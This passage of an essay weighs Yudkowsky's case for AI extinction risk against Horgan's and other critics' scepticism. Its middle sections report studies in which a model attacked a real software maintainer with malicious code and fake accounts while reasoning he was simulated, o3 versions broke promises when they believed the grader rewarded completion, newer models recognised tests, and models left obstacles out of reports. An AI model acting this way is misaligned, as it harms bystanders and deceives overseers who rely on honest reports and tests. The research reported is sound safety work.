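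The "human vices" argument is less comforting than it sounds, because a person with Hitler's values and unlimited power would not be safe either. For Barnett and colleagues to be right, bad behaviour must be rare and good behaviour must reflect good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares deny the second part. They reply that engineers trained the model repeatedly until it said friendly things, so its friendliness is not much evidence about what is going on inside. They argue that many different goals could make an AI act nicely in training, and that most of them would turn out badly if a much more powerful AI pursued them.

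Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, and most possible motives for sharing them may not be generous, but no sensible person would believe they were poisoned without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are right that counting possible goals doesn't show how likely each one is. However, the coworker comes from inside Yudkowsky's tiny dot. People have the same kind of brain as she does and thousands of years of experience with how kind coworkers behave when they get more power, but they have no such experience with AI.

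Bayes's theorem limits what both sides can claim. If seeing misbehaviour would raise the probability that AIs have dangerous goals, then not seeing it must lower that probability. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent, gives a certain kind of misbehaviour a 10 percent chance of appearing, and would move to 80 percent on seeing it. If it doesn't appear, they must drop to about 47 percent. So Yudkowsky and Soares can treat ordinary good behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely while citing the bad cases.

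### The replays of a cybersecurity test

In 2026 researchers began to test whether a model's actions match its words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

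The model had described this stranger as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an honest mistake explained the attack. The researchers replayed the run without internet access, starting just before the malicious code went in. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding between 0 and 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They tried nine different amounts of added information, with 25 replays for each. Separately, they asked the model what it thought of the situation.

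After about four additions of information about the harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have, and another was that the computer's clock correctly gave the year as 2026. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks more than reasoning honestly about them, though they lacked the training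 data to check.

The finding is some evidence against Horgan's hope that a system would become peaceful by realising something, because this one could say an act would hurt somebody and did it anyway. It doesn't refute moral internalism, since producing the right sentence may not count as grasping a moral truth. The behaviour also doesn't look especially alien, since people often talk themselves into things. The evidence concerns one kind of task, and Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested.

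### What the grader wants

The second experiment bears on the claim that training can shape behaviour without determining what a system wants. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to do what they intend will behave the same as one that wants a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader.

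The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was given a coding task it could finish only with that tool.

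| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked honest or dishonest depending on what it predicted would score well. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports and in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set users against company leaders without mentioning the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little during training. So the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

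This is good evidence for one part of the reply by Yudkowsky and Soares, because anyone who tested only the condition with 9 percent promise-breaking would have thought the model fairly honest. But they also wrote that the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict", and on that point the result supports Barnett and colleagues. The model's makers didn't intend the goal it got, but researchers had predicted for years that training on scores would produce a model that aims for high scores. Højmark and colleagues stress that they studied one training run and mostly short tasks. Neither experiment shows what a superintelligence would want, since both tested far weaker systems in a few narrow situations.

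### Will today's safety methods carry over?

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave a practical reason he might be wrong, which was that the tricks engineers develop for controlling weaker AIs might "carry over pretty well" to superhuman ones. According to the 2025 book, engineers can learn from mistakes while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough to do so, their methods have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and can't fetch back from Mars.

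His critics ask why the line should be so sharp. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody can easily switch off Microsoft, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Collier reports that Yudkowsky denies his argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. She thinks it does, because without a jump people would get more than one try at making AI safe.

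A slow approach gives more tries, but they help only if the failures are visible. AISI's larger experiment is a reason for caution about this. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which attacking an uninvolved third party might help with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did.

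That looks like the progress the optimists predict, and Anthropic says that biased reasoning has declined across its models, which it tentatively credits to changes in training. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The AISI researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. If it is mostly recognition, engineers are losing the feedback that made earlier technologies safe, gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

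Jakub Kraus, a journalist who covers AI policy, makes a better case for optimism. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests using AIs that are capable but not yet dangerous to do alignment research, and cheap models to monitor more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Their objection seems too strong, because an AI could help with alignment research without solving the whole problem. Monitoring can also fail, because if a model sincerely concludes that "this is only a simulation," its reasoning won't look suspicious to the monitor.

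Kraus also doubted the book's story of an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis but gets no real safety testing from its makers. He was right about the testing, since companies and governments were testing advanced models extensively by 2026. But this testing has not yet produced a method that anyone can show will work on a superintelligence.

### From a secret island to a treaty

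Yudkowsky's remedy in 2016 was research. The closed "Manhattan Project" on an island was a daydream, but MIRI tried something like it on a small scale. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, and in 2020 it said this research had largely failed.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". As Kraus recounts, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was "unattainable", though the date made the post look like a joke. He proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. This still gave people a reason to work, because every doubling of the odds is worth the same, whether it raises the chance of survival from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from a third to a half.

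A year later he called on governments to act. In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, in which governments would track every specialised AI chip sold and be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. The 2025 book calls for an international treaty to shut down any work that could lead to superintelligence. Collier writes that Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring.

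This is a striking change, because Yudkowsky had thought computers too widespread for any law to hold AI back for long. The best justification is that training a leading model turned out to take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make and which sit in buildings that use as much power as a town. Inspectors could count these chips much more easily than they could police ideas. Public attention also changed what politicians could propose.

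But much of the change came from despair about the alternative, which doesn't make a ban any more workable. According to Collier, the plan to monitor chips follows from a very specific set of beliefs, one of which is that an AI able to improve its own code would hardly depend on computing power. But if that belief is true, limits on chips will not contain such an AI. Yudkowsky could answer that the limits are meant to stop anyone from building one. That answer is fair for a while, but if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a training run that needs 20,000 chips today would need only eight in a little over four years.

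The treaty would therefore have to stop the research as well as the training runs, and research is much harder to inspect. It would also have to last until there was a better solution. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making people more intelligent, which could take decades.

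## Is the worry an escapist distraction?

An open-ended ban on a field of research is hard to justify if the danger is imaginary, and Horgan thought it was. In the 2016 interview, he said he had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war, inequality and other serious problems. He asked Yudkowsky, "Why am I wrong?"

Horgan had been making the charge since at least June 2008. In his *IEEE Spectrum* article, as quoted by The Dish, he called the Singularity a religious vision and attributed its appeal to a yearning for transcendence. He listed nine problems that engineers and scientists should work on instead, including nuclear proliferation, famine and AIDS. In his 2009 essay, which Zimmer quoted in Scientific American, he warned of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

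Horgan used the word "cult" again in *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 column for *Scientific American*, but made a different and rather better argument. *The New York Times* had implied that the Singularity deserved respect because successful people believed in it. Horgan replied that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics, and that their faith did not make resurrection any more credible. Kurzweil thought engineers could manage the brain's complexity because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper complexity, and that few of the promised medical benefits had arrived ten years after the first draft of the human genome. He turned to motives only at the end, wondering whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was just selling books, lectures and health supplements.

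### Goblins in the closet

Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was wrong because he was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that if somebody built an AI that tried to improve itself, whether its progress accelerated or stalled would depend on facts about algorithms, not on anyone's longing for heaven.

Yudkowsky compared this to a belief in closet goblins. Many people think it is rational to disbelieve in goblins because the belief is childish and stupid people hold it. He thought this was a bad reason for a true conclusion, since the same reasoning would lead people to disbelieve in goblins even if there were one in the closet. He thought the right method was to look in the closet or, if the door wouldn't open, to ask what else would be different if a goblin were there. He tried to do this for AI with evidence from chess programs and brains.

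By Bayes's theorem, having escapist followers is evidence against a claim only to the extent that false claims are likelier than true ones to attract them. Suppose a theory about godlike machines has a 90 percent chance of attracting escapists if it is true and a 95 percent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, so somebody who gave the theory a 50 percent chance should lower that to about 49 percent after learning that it attracts escapists. The ratio would be much lower if escapists were the only believers, because a true claim with good evidence should also persuade some people who don't find it appealing. Horgan didn't argue that they were, and it would have been hard to do so because the standard AI textbook discussed the idea.

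Psychological explanations are also suspiciously easy to find. Horgan's explanation, the wish for paradise, fits Kurzweil, who hoped to live forever, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he told Horgan that outcomes are "not good by default". Critics of the pessimists therefore cite dread instead. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a *New Statesman* review, Watkins (2025) attributes Yudkowsky's fears partly to "a very human obsession with death". An essay published by the Social Science Research Council treats warnings about AI as expressing "repressed ancient anxieties", which are of less concern to policymakers. If critics can attribute optimism to hope and pessimism to dread, they can find a psychological explanation for any belief about AI, whether or not it is true.

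### Motives and missed dates

Yudkowsky's claim that psychoanalyzing people "never works" goes too far, because most readers can't check an argument about algorithms and have to rely partly on who is making it. Suppose an honest expert would warn of a danger 80 percent of the time if it is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't, which gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who profits from warning people will do it in either case, so their warning has a ratio of 1. If a listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be honest or a profiteer, the chance of a warning is 90 percent if the danger is real and 60 percent if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5. A bad motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't turn it into evidence of safety.

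Horgan argued from motives in this way in his December 2020 *Scientific American* column, *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* Elon Musk had called superintelligent AI the biggest existential crisis facing humanity, and Horgan suspected that Musk, an AI investor, was promoting the technology by frightening people. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, made a similar point in *Noema* magazine. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his remark that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are building the systems they warn against.

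That is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about the danger, but a weaker one to discount Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the executives' companies down. Yudkowsky does have a book to sell and a reputation that depends on the danger being real. Horgan has motives too. He makes his living by attacking experts, and in the 2020 column he called his view that machines will never match people "my guess, and my hope".

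Failed predictions are better evidence than motives because they test how well the forecasters reason. American Heritage's *myth artificial intelligence* (2001) collects some famous ones. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, said the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Around the same time, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985. Another failed forecast appeared in an article Horgan edited for *IEEE Spectrum* in 1984, in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon take over the work of lawyers, doctors and financial experts. Hayes-Roth laughed and told Horgan, "You've got a mean streak," when Horgan later tracked him down and asked how the predictions had turned out.

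These failures are good reasons to distrust confident dates, but they are much weaker evidence that human-level AI is impossible. Suppose that in 1966 somebody gave such AI a 50 percent chance of being possible and thought that, if possible, it was equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 200 years. Fifty years without it would have lowered that 50 percent to about 43 percent by the time of the interview. Past predictions of human extinction are even less informative, since any that people can now look up must have failed.

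Kurzweil did give dates, so anyone can score his forecasts. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he rated his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, but some independent estimates were much lower. Yudkowsky gave Horgan no date for superintelligence, which protected him from Simon's mistake but made his forecast harder to test.

The sceptics have been wrong too. In a 2008 article, partly preserved in Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), Horgan reported that the most powerful computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Within a few years neural networks were learning to do this from labelled photographs.

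### Malaria nets or alignment research

Horgan also objected that even a reasonable worry can be a distraction if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Yudkowsky answered by describing two conceivable worlds. In the first, there is no superintelligence, or it is easy to control, so all of MIRI's work was unnecessary and the money could have bought mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation. In the second, people work hard against malaria and climate change, but nobody solves alignment, and the children saved by the nets grow up and are killed in their sleep by nanomachines.

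Yudkowsky attached a "vivid detail warning" to the nanomachines because he didn't know how the end would come. But he thought that people who can picture a net over a child's bed should also be willing to picture the other disaster. He said the question was which of the two worlds was more probable, and he thought it was the second.

That isn't quite the right question, because it leaves out whether the research would help. Let N be the number of people alive, p the probability that unaligned AI would otherwise kill them all, and h the fraction of that risk that a donation removes. The expected number of lives saved is

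N × p × h.

Suppose nets save one life for every $5,000, so $1 million saves 200 people. With N at 8 billion, the same money spent on alignment does at least as well if p × h is at least one in 40 million. That requires h to be at least one in 36 million if p is 90 percent, and at least one in 4 million if p is 10 percent. So Yudkowsky could think the first world much more likely and still prefer the research. He could also think the second nearly certain and still prefer the nets, if he believed the research was hopeless.

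Most of the disagreement should therefore be about h, which is far harder to estimate than p. Researchers can compare deaths among children who do and don't sleep under nets, but nobody can run a trial that detects a change of one part in 4 million in the risk of extinction. Aaronson, whom Horgan had also interviewed, discusses the problem in *Book Review*, about Tom Chivers's book on Yudkowsky's circle. He separates the question of whether the worriers are right from the question of whether anyone can do anything meaningful today.

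MIRI said in 2020 that the research it had kept private had largely failed, which suggests a low h for at least some of its work. Watkins calls Yudkowsky one of the key figures behind the AI industry's ideas, and if his warnings helped inspire the companies he now wants to close, some of the money spent on spreading them made things worse.

Yudkowsky also understated the value of the nets when he said that in the second world they end up "making no difference", because a child who survives malaria and dies thirty years later has still had those thirty years of life.

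Yudkowsky's case for starting early has held up better. He said MIRI's mission was to do the research that people in thirty years would desperately wish had begun thirty years earlier. Many forecasters now expect superhuman AI well before 2046, so 2016 was not too soon to start. The drawback of starting then was that nobody knew what kind of AI they were preparing for.

Horgan never showed that the worry was taking much away from other causes. By the goblin rule, he should have looked for the missing engineers or dollars, and a small nonprofit can't have diverted many of either in 2016. The AI industry much more plausibly diverts both. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

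### Horgan's guess

Yudkowsky's answers didn't persuade Horgan. Later in 2016, Horgan published *The Singularity and the Neural Code* in *Scientific American*. It updates the 2008 article, lists the interview as further reading, and repeats the sentence about escapist fantasies almost word for word.

The December 2020 column is Horgan's fullest case against AI itself. It appeared about half a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, and in it Horgan mostly looked at the evidence, as Yudkowsky had asked. He cited a review that found only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code, and an examination of 40 AI start-ups that found many much less valuable than the hype suggested. A Google Health team had announced a program that beat people at diagnosing breast cancer, but other scientists complained that the team had published too little detail for anyone to check.

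These criticisms of the field were fair in 2020, and some still apply because AI companies continue to withhold important evidence. But the evidence on breast cancer screening has improved a great deal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomized trial of another system with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 percent. The AI-supported group had no more false alarms.

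The column's weakness is its conclusion that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence". The poor studies and weak start-ups Horgan listed are evidence of slow progress, but they can't show that machines will never get there. His real reason was that the mind remains as mysterious as ever. Engineers have since built very capable systems without solving that mystery.

Mathematics is the clearest case. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Horgan's guess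 has already failed in mathematical research, which most people would have called a high point of human intelligence. It could survive in a narrower form, because machines don't yet equal people at everything.

### What Erik Larson claimed in 2023

Horgan's next long report on AI, *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023), was mostly a summary of a talk by Erik Larson, a computer scientist who had founded two AI companies. Horgan had invited him to speak at Stevens Institute in October 2023. He had already taken part of the argument of his 2020 column from Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Horgan introduced Larson with obvious approval, but the claims about ChatGPT are Larson's.

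Larson began by conceding that ChatGPT had overcome language-processing problems that his book had predicted nobody would solve soon. He still thought it was probably a dead end as a route to superintelligence, because it lacked common sense. His test was *abduction*, or reasoning from an observation to its most likely cause. Someone who sees a wet street infers rain, but a burst hydrant or children with water guns could also explain it, and choosing between these explanations requires a model of how the world works. In Larson's view, ChatGPT only predicted sequences of words from past examples.

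The "dead end" claim now looks wrong, because the leading systems of 2026 grew out of the same kind of language model. Larson could reply that developers had to add much to it, especially reinforcement learning, and that a mathematical proof tests logic more than common sense. This reply has some merit. The Claude model in the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, made an abductive error when it decided that a real software maintainer was simulated. But if a system can make major discoveries and still lack common sense, common sense is less necessary for a powerful AI than Larson assumed.

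He also said that ChatGPT was of "almost zero value" for reasoning about current events, because its information stopped at January 2022. This claim was out of date before Horgan published it. In a postscript, Horgan reports that Larson later said Microsoft had connected ChatGPT to its search engine in September, though Larson described the result as basically summaries of web pages. Chatbots now search the web routinely. The information a model learns in training still becomes outdated, which is probably why some models in the Institute's replays treated a clock showing 2026 as suspicious.

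Larson may have been right in 2023 that ChatGPT was "not causing a major splash in the business world", but that is clearly no longer true. Salon (2026) reports that nearly every company in the S&P 500 is experimenting with AI. Fortune puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it isn't yet clear whether the investment will pay off, despite strong demand.

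His complaint about reliability has held up best. He said ChatGPT sometimes confabulates, meaning it invents a false answer or explanation, and that there is "no principled way" to know beforehand which questions will cause this. He called the flaw "fatal". Models still fail in ways that are hard to predict. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In October, the company had to withdraw three mathematical papers over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…*.

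But an unpredictable flaw is fatal only if nobody can catch the mistakes. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how strangely the model behaved while finding it. Medicine has no such checker, so people have to review the AI's decisions. In a Utah pilot described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), an AI may prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Larson's objection is still serious where errors are hard to spot or impossible to undo, and Yudkowsky's worry starts from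 the same cases.

Larson repeated the charge of distraction in a new form, arguing that stories about machines that turn "sentient and nasty" draw attention from the real dangers of AI, such as misinformation and autonomous weapons. The complaint is fair to make about films, but the AI that Yudkowsky described to Horgan needs neither feelings nor malice. Larson also feared that automating warfare would put humanity's future "into the hands of these systems", so he and Yudkowsky both worry about people losing control to AI.

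### Jellyfish and killer robots

Horgan has kept writing about AI in his online journal, including in the columns "The Singularity Cult" (October 2025) and "I Hate AI!" (March 2026). *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (February 2026) is more playful. In it, he recalls a 1981 drug trip in which he became an all-powerful computer at the end of time. He guesses that such a machine would try to work out why anything exists, fail, and "go bonkers", but admits he could be wrong, since he was tripping.

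In the column, Horgan doesn't defend the word "never" or discuss whether the machine would be dangerous. He does report an idea very close to one of Yudkowsky's, the science writer Philip Ball's view that human minds are a minuscule part of an infinite set of possible minds. Horgan then imagines a superintelligent cyborg jellyfish drifting past a black hole. Yudkowsky would probably object that a mind from elsewhere in that set wouldn't necessarily care about Horgan's favourite question.

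Horgan still dislikes speculation when he thinks it displaces more urgent matters. He opens *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?* (March 2026) by complaining about philosophers who focus on "sci-fi versus real-world problems". His example is a talk on whether AIs might be conscious and deserve rights.

### The worry goes public

Fear of AI has spread beyond a few enthusiasts. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without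 human direction, which is very nearly the one threshold Yudkowsky told Horgan he cared about.

By the goblin rule, all of this is weak evidence that the danger is real. Most poll respondents have not studied the question, and many have heard the same warnings, so the 73 percent figure does not reflect thousands of independent judgments. Burnham's warning could carry slightly more weight because his government has its own team testing advanced models, but the test results are better evidence than a politician's speech about them.
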